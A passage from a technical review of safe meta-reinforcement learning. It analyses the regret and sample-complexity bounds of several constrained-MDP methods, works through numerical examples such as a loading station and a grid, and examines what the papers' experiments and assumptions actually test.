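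$$\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal U|\ln(2N/\delta)}{N-|\mathcal U|}}>\delta,$$

the algorithm doubles $N$ and starts again with a new batch.

Picking the most useful task each time doesn't always give the shortest list, but Ni and Kamgarpour bound the list's length by $(C_\varepsilon+1)\ln(1/\delta)$, about seven times the covering number for $\delta=0.001$. Their proof assumes that the batch contains the ideal reference tasks, which has probability zero when tasks vary continuously. Using the covering number for radius $\varepsilon/2$ fixes the proof, because any two tasks within $\varepsilon/2$ of the same point are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. This at most doubles the bound when only one parameter varies.

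For each reference task, the algorithm computes a near-optimal policy, which may exceed the limit by up to $\varepsilon$. It also computes a single safe policy $\pi_s$ that has a margin of at least $\xi$ in every reference task, which is possible under the simultaneous Slater condition. It records the reward and slack of both policies in each reference task to use as predictions in the test phase.

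### Mixing the safe policy with a candidate

A stored policy can be dangerous in the wrong task. At the station, "always left" has a cost of 0 if the goods are on the left and 10 if the hazard is there. The learner therefore begins with the safe policy and gradually introduces a candidate policy.

The candidate is the stored policy with the highest predicted reward. Before each run, the learner chooses at random between following the candidate for the whole run, with probability $\alpha$, and following the safe policy. The expected slack of this mixture is a weighted average,

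$$\alpha\,g(\pi)+(1-\alpha)\,g(\pi_s),$$

where $g$ is the slack and $\pi$ is the candidate. The predicted reward and slack of the mixture are weighted averages in the same way.

The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero. After each run, the learner compares the average reward and slack so far with their predicted values. If either differs from its prediction by more than sampling error and the distance to the reference task can explain, the candidate belongs to the wrong task, so the learner discards it, picks the remaining policy with the highest predicted reward, and returns to $\alpha=0$. If the predictions hold for long enough, the learner raises $\alpha$ and begins a new stage.

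How far $\alpha$ may rise depends on what the data have ruled out. Each stage lasts for at least

$$\frac{32\ln(4K/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^2v^2}$$

runs, where $K$ is the total number of test runs and $v$ is the predicted slack of the current mixture. That is enough to keep the sampling error below $v/4$. Since the test allows a further discrepancy of $v/4$, the true slack is at least $v/2$, apart from terms in $\varepsilon$.

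In the first stage, this shows that the safe policy's slack is at least half its predicted value $v_s$. The learner still knows nothing about the candidate and has to allow for the lowest possible slack, $-1/(1-\gamma)$. The largest weight that is safe even then is

$$\alpha_1=\frac{v_s}{v_s+2/(1-\gamma)}.$$

Later stages give evidence about the candidate itself. If it had a very low slack, its share of the runs would have pulled the average down further than the data allow. This limits the harm from a small increase in its weight, and the resulting rule is simple when $\varepsilon$ is negligible: each stage multiplies the odds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ by $3/2$. (The main text of the paper omits a factor of $\varepsilon$ from the constant in this rule, which would make the weight fall instead of rise. The appendix has the correct version.)

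### The algorithm at the loading station

Suppose the goods are on the right and the hazard is on the left. The safe policy only goes up or down, which earns nothing and has a slack of 1. "Always left" and "always right" both have a predicted reward of 10. Suppose the learner happens to try "always left" first.

With $K=10$ million and $\delta=0.001$, the first stage takes about 78,000 runs, all with the safe policy. The weight then rises to $1/21$. The mixture has a predicted reward of 0.48 and a predicted slack of 1, but its true reward is 0 and its true slack is 0.52. After about 21,500 more runs, the difference exceeds the tolerance and the learner discards "always left".

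The expected cost during those 21,500 runs is 0.48, below the limit of 1, so the learner has met its requirement for safe exploration. But the guarantee covers only the average over the random choice of policy. In about 1,000 of the runs, the robot follows "always left" and drives into the hazard on every trip, for a cost of 10.

The learner then turns to "always right" and repeats the first stage. The weight starts at $1/21$ and needs 19 increases to pass 99 per cent, which takes about another 1.6 million runs. Much of that effort goes into confirming the safe policy twice and guarding against possibilities that don't arise at the station.

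Progress is slower still when the best policy uses up the whole limit, as in the small grid. The candidate then has no slack, so the mixture's predicted slack shrinks in proportion to $1-\alpha$. The required number of runs grows like $1/(1-\alpha)^2$, so a stage at $\alpha = 0.9$ takes a hundred times as many runs as the first stage. Each of those runs loses less reward, though, because the robot follows the safe policy only a tenth of the time.

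### Safe exploration and regret

Theorem 4.2 states what the two algorithms achieve together. It requires that $(8L+18)\varepsilon\le\xi$, so that the errors from using reference tasks are small compared with the safety margin. With probability at least

$$1-26\delta-9\delta\ln C_\varepsilon(\mathcal D,\delta),$$

every policy in the $K$ test runs then satisfies the constraint, and the regret is at most

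$$\sum_{k=1}^K\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_k)\big)\;\le\;\tilde{\mathcal O}\left(\frac{1}{\xi(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[\sqrt{CK}+\frac{\varepsilon K}{1-\gamma}\Big]\right),$$

where $C$ is the covering number $C_\varepsilon(\mathcal D,\delta)$ and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. This regret compares the learner with the best permitted policy for the test task, over runs of that one task. It is not an average over a sequence of tasks.

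Safety follows by induction. The safe policy has a margin of at least $\xi$ in the nearest reference task, so its margin in the test task is at least $\xi-\varepsilon L$. At each stage, the algorithm confirms enough slack to cover the next increase in weight, so the next mixture is also safe.

The regret proof first shows that the learner never discards the policy of the nearest reference task, because its predictions are accurate. The learner always picks the remaining policy with the highest predicted reward, so the current prediction is never much below the true optimum. The shortfall in each run has four parts: the small error in that prediction, the reward lost by following the safe policy part of the time, the difference between the prediction and the observed reward, and sampling noise.

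The elimination rule limits the difference between prediction and observation. A candidate that survives for $n$ runs adds an error of at most order $\sqrt n$, apart from terms in $\varepsilon$. With $E$ candidates sharing $K$ runs, these errors sum to at most order $\sqrt{EK}$. The covering number enters the regret because $E$ is at most the length of the list.

Guaranteeing safety adds regret because following the safe policy loses reward. In an appendix, Ni and Kamgarpour analyse a version that immediately gives each candidate full weight. The term with the covering number then falls to $\sqrt{C_\varepsilon K}/(1-\gamma)$, which is ten times smaller at $\gamma=0.9$ and $\xi=1$, but the total constraint violation grows at the same rate.

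The other term in the regret grows in proportion to $K$, because a policy stored for a slightly different task remains slightly suboptimal. Only a finer list of reference tasks reduces this term.

### From regret to a number of samples

Corollary 4.3 turns the theorem into the number of real-world steps that the learner needs to return a policy within order $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. For this purpose, $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy in reward, and the learner has to choose the radius of the neighbourhoods to suit it. To bring the part of the regret that grows with $K$ below $\varepsilon$ per run, the radius must be $\varepsilon'=\xi\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3$. The square-root part is below $\varepsilon$ per run after about $C/\big(\xi^2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4\big)$ runs. Each run has about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which gives a total of

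$$\tilde{\mathcal O}\left(\frac{C_{\varepsilon'}(\mathcal D,\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^5(\xi\varepsilon)^2}\right).$$

The returned policy picks one of the $K$ test policies at random, and it is safe because all of them are.

Apart from the covering number, this bound has the same form as those for learning a single CMDP from scratch. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) gives $|S||A|/\big(\xi^2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5\big)$ for learning in a simulator when the returned policy must satisfy the constraint exactly. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* gives a similar bound for a learner that can only run policies, with the episode length in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Training on other tasks therefore replaces the number of state-action pairs in the bound with the number of reference tasks.

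Those two single-task methods may violate the constraint while they learn. Among methods that stay safe throughout, Ni and Kamgarpour consider DOPE+ the best one that estimates transitions, and they give its requirement as $|S|^2|A|/\big(\xi^2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^6\big)$. In a grid with 49 cells and 4 actions, at $\gamma=0.9$, the meta-learner's bound is lower than that of DOPE+ if the covering number is below about 96,000.

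Whether the bound is lower than the one for DOPE+ depends on the accuracy. Suppose the tasks differ in one parameter that is uniform between 0 and 1, the distance between tasks equals the difference in that parameter, and $\xi=1$. An accuracy of 0.1 requires a radius of 0.0001 and 5,000 reference tasks, and the bound is 19 times lower than the one for DOPE+. An accuracy of 0.001 requires 500,000 reference tasks, and the bound is five times higher. The paper's own comparison doesn't show this effect because it uses neighbourhoods of radius $\varepsilon$. Even at an accuracy of 0.1, the single-task bound that permits violations is lower than the multi-task bound, because the grid has only 196 state-action pairs.

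Training helps less as the required accuracy rises, which agrees with an earlier result. Ye and colleagues proved that for some sets of tasks, even exact knowledge of the task distribution reduces regret by at most a factor of 16 once the number of runs is large enough. By then, the learner's own data contain far more information about the task than the distribution does.

### How many reference tasks the theorem needs

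The condition on $\varepsilon$ alone requires a long list of reference tasks. At $\gamma=0.9$, $8L+18$ is 1,538, so $\varepsilon$ can be at most $\xi/1538$. With $\xi=1$, each reference task covers an interval of length $2/1538$ in the parameter, so covering a range from 0 to 1 takes about 770 tasks. If several parameters vary independently and the distance is the largest difference in any of them, the total is the product of the numbers needed for each parameter. The table shows the results for $\delta=0.001$.

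| Parameters that vary | Reference tasks | Final training batch (upper bound) | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 770 | $1.1\times10^{12}$ tasks | 91% |
| 2 | 590,000 | $1.9\times10^{15}$ tasks | 85% |
| 5 | $2.7\times10^{14}$ | $3.5\times10^{24}$ tasks | 67% |

The batch sizes come from the paper's proof, which shows that training stops once the batch reaches $N_0=4C\ln^2(C/\delta)/\delta^2$. The batch size doubles each time, so the final batch may be as large as $2N_0$. This bound is conservative, but the stopping rule still requires at least 24 billion tasks for a list of 770. The first batch has 48 million tasks, whatever the distribution. The algorithm compares every pair in a batch, so a batch of $10^{12}$ tasks would require around $10^{24}$ comparisons.

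A larger $\delta$ would allow smaller training batches, because the batch size depends on $1/\delta^2$. But at $\delta=0.01$, the theorem guarantees only a 14 per cent probability of success for one parameter. Raising the guarantee from 91 to 99 per cent requires $\delta\approx0.00012$ and about a hundred times as many tasks.

Some of this work is avoidable. The designer of a simulator usually chooses the ranges of its parameters, and could space 770 reference tasks evenly over a range from 0 to 1. That covers every task without sampling and removes most of the terms in the failure probability. A concentrated distribution also needs fewer reference tasks. If the parameter is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, about 150 reference tasks cover 99.9 per cent of tasks. Neither remedy does much to limit the exponential growth in the number of reference tasks as the number of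 parameters increases, and Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that training offers little benefit for a uniform distribution in many dimensions.

The largest permitted $\varepsilon$ is also too coarse to be useful. It guarantees only that the nearest stored policy is within 5.4 of the optimum, when no policy can earn more than 10. Guaranteeing a stored policy within 0.1 of the optimum takes about 42,000 reference tasks for one parameter. If the safe policy's margin is exactly $\xi$, the rule for $\alpha$ also keeps the candidate's weight at or below one half.

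A probability of success below one also changes the meaning of safety. Xu and Zhu require the starting policy to satisfy the constraint in every task. In Ni and Kamgarpour's method, training finds a policy that is safe in every reference task, but up to a share $6\delta$ of all tasks may lie outside every neighbourhood, and in those tasks even the first policy may violate the constraint. At $\delta=0.001$ this is at most 0.6 per cent of tasks, but they are the unusual ones, where a policy designed for the others is least likely to be safe.

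### What the matching lower bound establishes

Ni and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound (Theorem 5.1). For some task distribution, any algorithm that returns a safe policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum needs at least as many samples from the test task as the upper bound in Corollary 4.3, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

The proof builds the task distribution by extending a hard example from *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*. A robot makes a series of left or right choices that lead it to one of $2^m$ gates. Behind each gate is a state that holds the robot with some probability at each step. In the base task, one gate has a slightly higher holding probability than the rest. Every other task is the same except that a second gate, different for each task, has an even higher holding probability, which changes the best policy. All the tasks are equally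 likely.

The differences in probability are of order $\xi\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3$, just large enough to matter for an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy. Detecting one takes about $1/\big(\xi^2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5\big)$ samples. If a learner tries some gate less often than this in the base task, it can't tell the base task from the one in which that gate is special, so it must return the wrong policy in one of them. It therefore has to test every gate, so the total number of samples is proportional to the number of tasks. Any two tasks are further apart than the radius of the neighbourhoods, so the covering number equals the number of tasks.

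The result holds even if the learner can sample any state and action of the test task directly, which is easier than having to run policies, and even if only the returned policy must be safe. The algorithm with safe exploration reaches the same order, so keeping every test policy safe adds at most logarithmic factors in this worst case, provided that training has supplied an initial safe policy.

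The two bounds match for the constructed distribution, so no better guarantee can hold for all distributions if it depends only on the covering number, $\xi$, $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$. This doesn't show that every distribution with a covering number of 770 is equally hard. The theorem also requires $\delta$ to be so small that the learner must not fail on any of the tasks.

In the example used to prove the algorithm optimal, the number of states grows with the number of tasks. With $2^m$ tasks, there are $6\times2^m-1$ states and two actions, so $|S||A|$ is about twelve times the covering number. A single-task learner with no training would need a number of samples of the same order. Leaving aside safety during learning, training therefore reduces the number of samples in this example by at most a constant factor.

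Practical tasks often have more structure. If 770 tasks differ only in the friction of the floor, a robot can estimate the friction from how far it slides and rule out most of the tasks at once. Mutti and Tamar formalise this idea for tasks without constraints. If the learner can always find a state and action that split the remaining candidates into two groups of similar size, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of tasks. About ten such splits would be enough for 770 candidates. They obtain a similar gain if a few policies reveal the task, whichever one it is. Ni and Kamgarpour suggest using this kind of structure in future work. With constraints, an action used to identify the task must also be safe in every task that remains possible.

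### The grid experiment

Ni and Kamgarpour tested their method in a seven-by-seven grid. The robot earns a reward of 10 per step once it reaches the goal, and entering an unsafe cell in the third or fifth column incurs a cost of 10. The discount factor is 0.9, and the limit on the expected discounted cost is 1.5. The tasks differ only in their noise level, the probability that a random move replaces the intended one. It lies between 0 and 0.5 and is drawn from a truncated normal distribution centred on 0.3.

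When the noise is low, the best policy is a shortcut up the fourth column, between the unsafe cells. As the noise increases, a random move is more likely to push the robot into one of them, and the best policy switches to a longer route along the edge of the grid. The best policy earns more reward when there is less noise, so a learner that picks the highest predicted reward will start with policies for less noisy grids. Those policies are risky in a noisy grid, so this is a fair test of the mixing rule.

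The comparison covered ten test tasks and three other methods: Xu and Zhu's, DOPE+, and the method that adds the logarithm of the slack to the reward. All four methods started from the same safe policy and kept the expected cost within its limit throughout. The new method had about half the regret of the best other method.

Much of this advantage probably comes from how much information the learner started with. Its list already contained a near-optimal policy for almost any noise level it could encounter, whereas DOPE+ and the logarithmic method got only the safe policy from training. Varying only one parameter is also the easiest case for a method whose list grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

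The experiment tested the test phase much more than the training phase, because the three steps that training relies on were exact. The program compared tasks by their noise levels. It found the optimal policy for each reference task by linear programming, using the known transition probabilities. Its safe policy was the optimal policy at a noise level of 0.5, because a policy that satisfies the limit there also satisfies it in every grid with less noise. But in most problems, no single task is the most dangerous for every policy. At the station, for example, the two kinds of task are dangerous for opposite policies.

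After scaling rewards and costs in this grid to the range the theorem assumes, the limit is 0.15, so the margin $\xi$ can be at most 0.15 and $\varepsilon$ at most about 0.0001. A change in the noise level changes the transition probabilities by three quarters as much. Meeting the theorem's condition for all noise levels from 0 to 0.5 would therefore take at least 1,900 reference tasks, even though the problem has only 49 cells and one unknown number.

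## The size of the bounds in numbers and what the experiments tested

The bound of Khattar and colleagues requires no list of reference tasks, but it does require a very large number of policy updates in each task. To see how many, take a problem with 16 states and 4 actions, the size of the Frozen Lake grid in their experiments. Let $D^*=0.5$, so that the best common starting policy has an average divergence of 0.25. Suppose also that the learner has solved every earlier task exactly, and that there were enough of them to make the outer learner's regret negligible.

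### How many updates the bound requires

With the corrected constant $\sqrt{32}$, the bound on both the optimality gap and the constraint violation is

$$\bar R_i\;\le\;\sqrt{32}\,\sqrt{\frac{16\times4}{(1-\gamma)^3}}\;\frac{0.5}{\sqrt M}\;=\;\sqrt{\frac{512}{(1-\gamma)^3M}}.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$ this is $\sqrt{512{,}000/M}$. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so the largest possible return is 10, and a bound above 10 holds for any policy. The table shows how many updates per task bring the bound down to 10 and to 1.

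| Discount factor | Target for the bound | Learned start ($D^*=0.5$) | Uniform start | Learned start, sharper proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 (largest return) | 5,120 | 28,400 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 512,000 | 2.8 million | 5,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 (largest return) | 51,200 | 284,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 512 million | 2.8 billion | 50 million |

The figure of 512,000 is the product of 32 from the proof, 64 state-action pairs, 0.25 for task similarity and 1,000 for the discount factor. The discount factor has the largest effect, contributing a million at $\gamma=0.99$. Part of that increase only reflects larger returns. For an error of 10 per cent of the largest return, the bound requires 512,000 updates at $\gamma=0.9$ and 5.12 million at $\gamma=0.99$, a tenfold increase compared with a thousandfold increase for a fixed error.

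The last column uses the remainder from Hoeffding's lemma in the single-task proof. The rest of the derivation is unchanged and gives

$$\bar R_i\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt2\,D^*}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt M},$$

which doesn't contain the number of states or actions. At $\gamma=0.9$ it requires about a hundred times fewer updates. The advantage shrinks to a factor of ten at $\gamma=0.99$, because this version depends more strongly on the discount factor.

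These figures count updates and assume exact action values. If CRPO has to estimate the values, each update takes roughly $M$ steps of interaction, so 512,000 updates take about $2.6\times10^{11}$ steps in every task. The number of steps CRPO needs then grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$, compared with $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$ in Ni and Kamgarpour's bound. The $(1-\gamma)^{-3}$ rate here is for updates, so it can't be compared directly with theirs, which is for steps.

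The bounds also approach their many-task limits slowly. With the visitation-weighted average as the outer learner, the average divergence after $T$ tasks is at most $0.25+48\,(1+\ln(T+1))/T$. This bound falls below $\ln4$, the guarantee for a uniform start, after about 280 tasks. With online gradient descent and a floor of 0.01 on action probabilities, the general convex bound takes more than 200,000 tasks to fall below $\ln4$.

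### A tolerance larger than any cost

The theorem also uses its bound as CRPO's tolerance, so a bound above the largest return stops the constraint from having any effect. In the example with $\gamma=0.9$, the tolerance exceeds 10 until $M$ reaches 5,120. No policy can have a cost above 10, so until then every policy passes the cost test and CRPO only maximises reward. The theorem remains true, but enforcing the constraint would require a smaller tolerance, which the proof doesn't cover.

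The loading station is simple enough to allow a comparison between the bound and CRPO's actual behavior. The next table follows CRPO from a uniform start in a single task, with exact action values. The third column uses the theorem's step size and tolerance for each $M$. The fourth uses 0.05 for both at every $M$.

| Updates | Bound | Actual shortfall, prescribed settings | Actual shortfall, fixed settings |
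|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 94 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.2 | 1.05 | 0.0027 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.00003 |

After 20 updates with the prescribed settings, the robot's policy is still close to uniform. The returned policy has an average cost of 2.3 against a limit of 1, because the tolerance of 94 is too large to rule out any policy.

For larger $M$, the bound is about four times the actual shortfall, which is close for a worst-case result. Most of the apparent looseness comes from the step size. The proof must cover problems in which large steps are harmful, so the step size it uses for a million updates is 0.000013. At the station, a step nearly 4,000 times as large works far better, but this is an easy task in which the best policy always takes the same action.

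### What would test the scaling

A bound can be much too large and still correctly predict how performance changes. If it is four times too large for every number of updates $M$, quadrupling $M$ still halves the shortfall, as the bound predicts. At the station, going from 10,000 updates to a million reduces the bound by a factor of 10, the shortfall under the prescribed settings by a factor of 11, and the shortfall under the fixed settings by a factor of 100. The faster improvement under the fixed settings doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only an upper bound. Because the rate depends on the settings, researchers testing the scaling have to report how they set the step size.

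A good test would use small CMDPs, for which linear programming gives the exact optimal policies, so that the experimenter can compute $D^*$ and the true shortfall. It would then vary one quantity at a time:

- **Updates per task.** Separate experiments with different $M$, each with its own step size, should show a shortfall proportional to $1/\sqrt M$. A learning curve from a single run isn't a substitute, because the prescribed step size depends on the total number of updates.
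- **Task similarity.** After many tasks, doubling $D^*$ should double the shortfall if the step size is adjusted to match. With a fixed step size the relevant term of the bound grows with $D^{*2}$, so the prediction would be different.
- **Number of tasks.** With $M$ fixed, the square of the shortfall should fall towards a level proportional to $D^{*2}$, with the excess shrinking like $\ln T/T$ or $1/\sqrt T$.

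When the best policy uses up the whole constraint limit, CRPO's constraint violation tends to stay close to the tolerance, so the measured violation largely reflects the tolerance that the experimenter chose. Measuring it tests the theory only if the tolerance follows the theorem's formula.

Varying the number of tasks would be the most informative of the three, because with exact solutions the gap vanishes as $T$ grows under the printed Corollary 1 but levels off under the corrected version. Khattar and colleagues rely on the printed rate when they compare their work with a result by Kwon and colleagues (2021) on latent MDPs, where each episode may come from an unknown task. They convert that result into an average regret of order $1/\sqrt M$, which doesn't improve with the number of tasks, and present the decline with $T$ as an advantage of their bound. Under the corrected rate, the only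 advantage left is that the similarity-dependent part of their bound is smaller when the tasks are alike.

The gap would level off at the station with an even mix of tasks, because CRPO has to find the right side from scratch in each task.

### Four simulated problems

In their experiments, Khattar and colleagues instead tested whether their learned starting policy beats simpler ways of choosing one. They compared their method, Meta-SRL, with four alternatives. Random initialization uses no experience. The pre-trained baseline starts from the policy learned in one other task. Simple averaging solves the earlier tasks from random starts, then averages the resulting policies. Follow the Average Leader (FAL) also averages past policies, but updates the average as tasks arrive.

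(The appendix defines FAL as the average of the earlier *starting* policies. Taken literally, this would never move away from the first one, so the description in the main text is presumably the right one.)

| Problem | Tasks | What varies | High similarity | Low similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10 | position of the holes | grids differ from the first in one cell | each cell is frozen with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 |
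| Acrobot | 50 | mass and centre of gravity of the links | added noise with variance 0.1 | variance 0.3 |
| Half-Cheetah | 100 | target speed | 0.35 to 0.65 m/s | 0 to 1 m/s |
| Humanoid | 250 | walking direction | $-\pi/4$ to $\pi/4$ | $-\pi/4$ to $\pi/4$ |

The two ranges printed for Humanoid are identical. The simulator allows directions from $-\pi/2$ to $\pi/2$, so the second range may be a misprint of this interval.

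In Frozen Lake, the agent earns 2 for reaching the goal and incurs a cost of 1 for falling into a hole, and the limit on cost is 0.3. Acrobot has two constraints, one for each link, which penalise swinging in a prohibited direction. The simulated cheetah has to keep its head near a target height, and the humanoid has to keep its arms near set angles. After training, each method supplied the starting policy for a test task, and the experimenters repeated the test ten times. CRPO then updated the policy 8 times on Frozen Lake, using five episodes per update, and 5 times on Acrobot. The cheetah and humanoid results cover about 10 updates.

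When the tasks had low similarity, Meta-SRL reached high rewards and met the constraints sooner than the alternatives in Frozen Lake, Acrobot and Half-Cheetah. The pre-trained policy reached higher rewards in Acrobot but didn't satisfy both constraints. In Half-Cheetah, it earned high rewards but didn't meet the constraint within 10 updates. In the Humanoid runs labelled low-similarity, it met the constraint but didn't learn to walk well.

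When the tasks were very similar, the methods differed less. The pre-trained policy and FAL were competitive with Meta-SRL in Frozen Lake and Acrobot, with almost no constraint violations, and the pre-trained policy also did well in Half-Cheetah. This agrees with the theory, since any policy from a very similar task already diverges little from the new task's optimal policy. Simple averaging still did poorly.

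### Which predictions the runs test

These results support the claim that a well-chosen starting policy helps CRPO earn reward and meet its constraints quickly, but they do little to test the bounds. Each problem was run with only one number of training tasks, so the results don't show whether performance improves as $T$ grows. Comparing 10 tasks in Frozen Lake with 250 in Humanoid wouldn't show this either, because the two problems also differ in other ways.

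The experiments test only two levels of task similarity, and the paper doesn't report $D^*$ for either. In Half-Cheetah, the wider range of speeds is 3.3 times the narrower one. Without $D^*$ and the shortfall for both levels, a reader can't check whether the two grow in proportion. The runs can show at most that the shortfall grows as tasks become less similar.

The experiments also measure performance on a test task after training, whereas the theorems bound an average over all the tasks the learner has encountered. The ten repetitions use one test task, so they show how much CRPO's results vary between runs but not between tasks.

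Even in Frozen Lake, which otherwise matches the tabular theory, there are far too few updates for the bound to be useful. The paper gives neither the discount factor nor the tolerance. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $D^*=0.5$, the bound after 8 updates would be 253, or 506 after allowing for a reward of 2, but no policy can earn more than 2 if an episode ends at the goal, as in the standard game. CRPO must have used a much smaller tolerance than the theorem requires, since otherwise it would never have made a cost update.

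The outer learner also differs from the one in the theorems. In Frozen Lake, Meta-SRL takes an average of past policies weighted by their visitation distributions, instead of using online gradient descent. This is sensible because the average minimises the estimated loss exactly. Meta-SRL also adapts CRPO's step size from task to task. Khattar and colleagues attribute its advantage over FAL to both features, but no run has only one of them, so it isn't clear which matters more.

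Section 4 of the paper refers to the appendix for details on distribution shift, but the appendix has no separate experiment on it. In all four problems, the tasks vary around a fixed centre or within a fixed range and don't drift over time, so the experiments don't test the dynamic regret bounds.

### Neural networks and averaged parameters

Acrobot, Half-Cheetah and Humanoid depart further from the theory because their states are continuous, which makes the factor $|S|$ in the printed bound infinite. The sharper version above removes that factor, but two other assumptions still fail. The proof assumes that CRPO changes the action probabilities in each state separately, but a network shares its parameters across states. The outer learner needs a loss that is convex in what it adjusts, but the divergence isn't convex in a network's weights.

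Averaging the weights of two networks can produce a different policy even when both networks compute the same one. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute $\max(x,0)-\max(-x,0)$, which equals $x$. Swapping the hidden units gives a second network with the same output. The input and output weights are both $1$ and $-1$ in the first network, and both $-1$ and $1$ in the second. Averaging the two networks makes every weight zero, so the output is always 0.

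Simple averaging combines policies trained from different random starts, so their hidden units may not correspond. FAL trains each policy from the running average, so the hidden units are more likely to correspond. This may explain why simple averaging failed on similar tasks while FAL did well in Acrobot. Khattar and colleagues noticed a high variance among the learned parameters in Half-Cheetah, which fits this explanation.

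### Later comparisons

The later comparisons by Xu and Zhu and by Yuan and colleagues concern performance, not scaling. A method can perform worse than others in such a comparison even if its bound describes its behaviour correctly.

Newer approaches may not have an equivalent of $M$. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* builds on methods that model the agent's uncertainty about its task and adapt at test time without gradient updates. Its method learns safety value functions, which satisfy Bellman equations much as ordinary value functions do. A fair comparison with CRPO would have to count episodes in the new task instead of policy updates, and record violations both in each episode and by the final policy.

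## What the assumptions require of practical task distributions

The theorems apply to a new set of tasks only if those tasks meet the assumptions, which differ among the four main analyses.

| | Khattar and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Xu and Zhu | Ni and Kamgarpour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How tasks arrive | One after another, in any order | One after another, following a Markov chain | Training tasks, then a test task from the same distribution | Training tasks, then an unknown test task from the same distribution |
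| States and actions | Finite | Tested on one finite grid and three problems with continuous states | Tested on problems with continuous states | Finite or continuous |
| What makes tasks similar | Optimal policies close to one starting policy ($D^*$), or a short path length | The last task helps to predict the next | Conservative optima close to one safe policy | Few reference tasks cover nearly all others (covering number) |
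| What the learner must know beforehand | A suitable tolerance and, in the basic version, $D^*$ | Which actions are unsafe | The test task's costs and advantages | A simulator of the tasks and a policy safe in all of them |
| Policies whose violations are bounded | Returned policies | Every policy run | Every policy run | Every policy run in the test task |
| Form of the guarantee | Expected cost, averaged over tasks | Low probability of unsafe actions | Expected cost in every task | Expected cost, with high probability |

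Practical task distributions challenge these assumptions in different ways. One kind comes from robot simulators with randomised physics. Ni and Kamgarpour cite work on robot hands in which surface friction and joint damping are drawn from uniform, log-uniform or truncated Gaussian distributions over bounded intervals. Another kind comes from benchmark suites whose tasks require different skills, such as Meta-World, where a simulated arm has to open doors, close drawers and press buttons.

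The third is the restoration of electricity after a storm. In *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience*, Abdeen, Gill and Jin (2026) train a controller for a part of the power network cut off from the main grid. (Jin also worked on the paper by Khattar and colleagues.) The controller sets the output of local generators and batteries and the amount of power each critical load, such as a hospital, receives. Tasks differ in demand, load priorities, and wind and solar forecasts. On simulated networks with 13 and 123 connection points, the method adapted to a new scenario in 2 to 4 episodes, compared with 15 to 20 for ordinary reinforcement learning.

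### Tasks with the same states and actions

The analyses compare policies state by state, so all tasks must have the same states and actions. Changing the friction or damping in a simulator meets this requirement. So does restoring the power network, because its wiring stays the same throughout a restoration. But a controller built for a network with 13 connection points has the wrong inputs and outputs for one with 123.

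Benchmark suites differ in how much their tasks have in common. Every task in Meta-World uses the same arm, so the tasks share its movements. Xu and Zhu's test problems include a cheetah and a humanoid, which have different joints. Their learning curves show separate training for each environment, so their tasks vary only within an environment.

A designer could force different problems into one format by adding unused inputs and a label that identifies the task, but this makes $D^*$ misleading. If the label is part of the state, no two kinds of task share a state, so the best starting policy follows the optimal policy for whichever kind the label identifies. $D^*$ is then zero, however different the tasks are.

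Adding task labels increases the number of states, and the regret term grows with that number. For a 16-cell grid with four actions and 100 kinds of task, the labelled problem has 1,600 states. The regret term for the visitation-weighted average is then $4{,}800\,(1+\ln(T+1))/T$, which falls below $\ln4$, the guarantee for a uniform start, after about 40,000 tasks, or 400 of each kind. If labels never repeat, as with a continuously varying forecast, a tabular learner transfers nothing. A neural network might still transfer something between similar labels, but the tabular theorems don't cover this.

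### Continuous actions and deterministic physics

Robot controllers usually choose continuous quantities, such as joint torques. If the optimal policy always applies one exact torque, its KL divergence from any smooth distribution over torques is infinite. Practical policies therefore add random noise, and $D^*$ depends on how much they add.

Suppose that the best torque varies between tasks according to a normal distribution with variance $V$, and that each task's policy adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a problem with one state,

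$$D^{*2}=\tfrac12\ln\!\Big(1+\frac V{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

If the best torques have a standard deviation of 0.1, then $D^{*2}$ is 0.02 for a noise level of $\sigma=0.5$, 0.35 for $\sigma=0.1$ and 2.3 for $\sigma=0.01$. Because $D^*$ changes with the noise level even when the tasks stay the same, a reported value for a robot would mean little without $\sigma$.

The covering number has a different problem with continuous states, where it can be infinite. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that it is finite if the decision problem changes continuously with its parameters. But the total variation between two transition distributions is 1 whenever they have no outcomes in common, and physics simulators usually compute a single next state for each state and action. If a tiny change in friction lowers a robot's next speed by 1 mm/s, the two next-state distributions don't overlap, and the tasks are as far apart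 as possible. Each reference task then covers only one value of friction, so no finite list covers a continuous range.

Noise in the physics restores continuity, but the distance between tasks then depends on the size of the noise. If the next speed has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 mm/s, shifting the mean by 1 mm/s gives a total variation distance of 0.38. With a standard deviation of 10 mm/s, the distance is 0.04. The earlier calculation for Ni and Kamgarpour's theorem, with $\gamma=0.9$ and a margin of 1, required a distance of at most 0.00065. Meeting that limit would take a standard deviation of about 600 mm/s, roughly 600 times the difference in speed between the tasks.

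A distance based on how far apart the next states are would treat the two frictions as similar. The proof would then also need to assume that a policy's expected reward and cost change only slightly when the robot starts from a slightly different state. That assumption is reasonable on an open floor but fails at the edge of a staircase.

### Small changes that reverse the best decision

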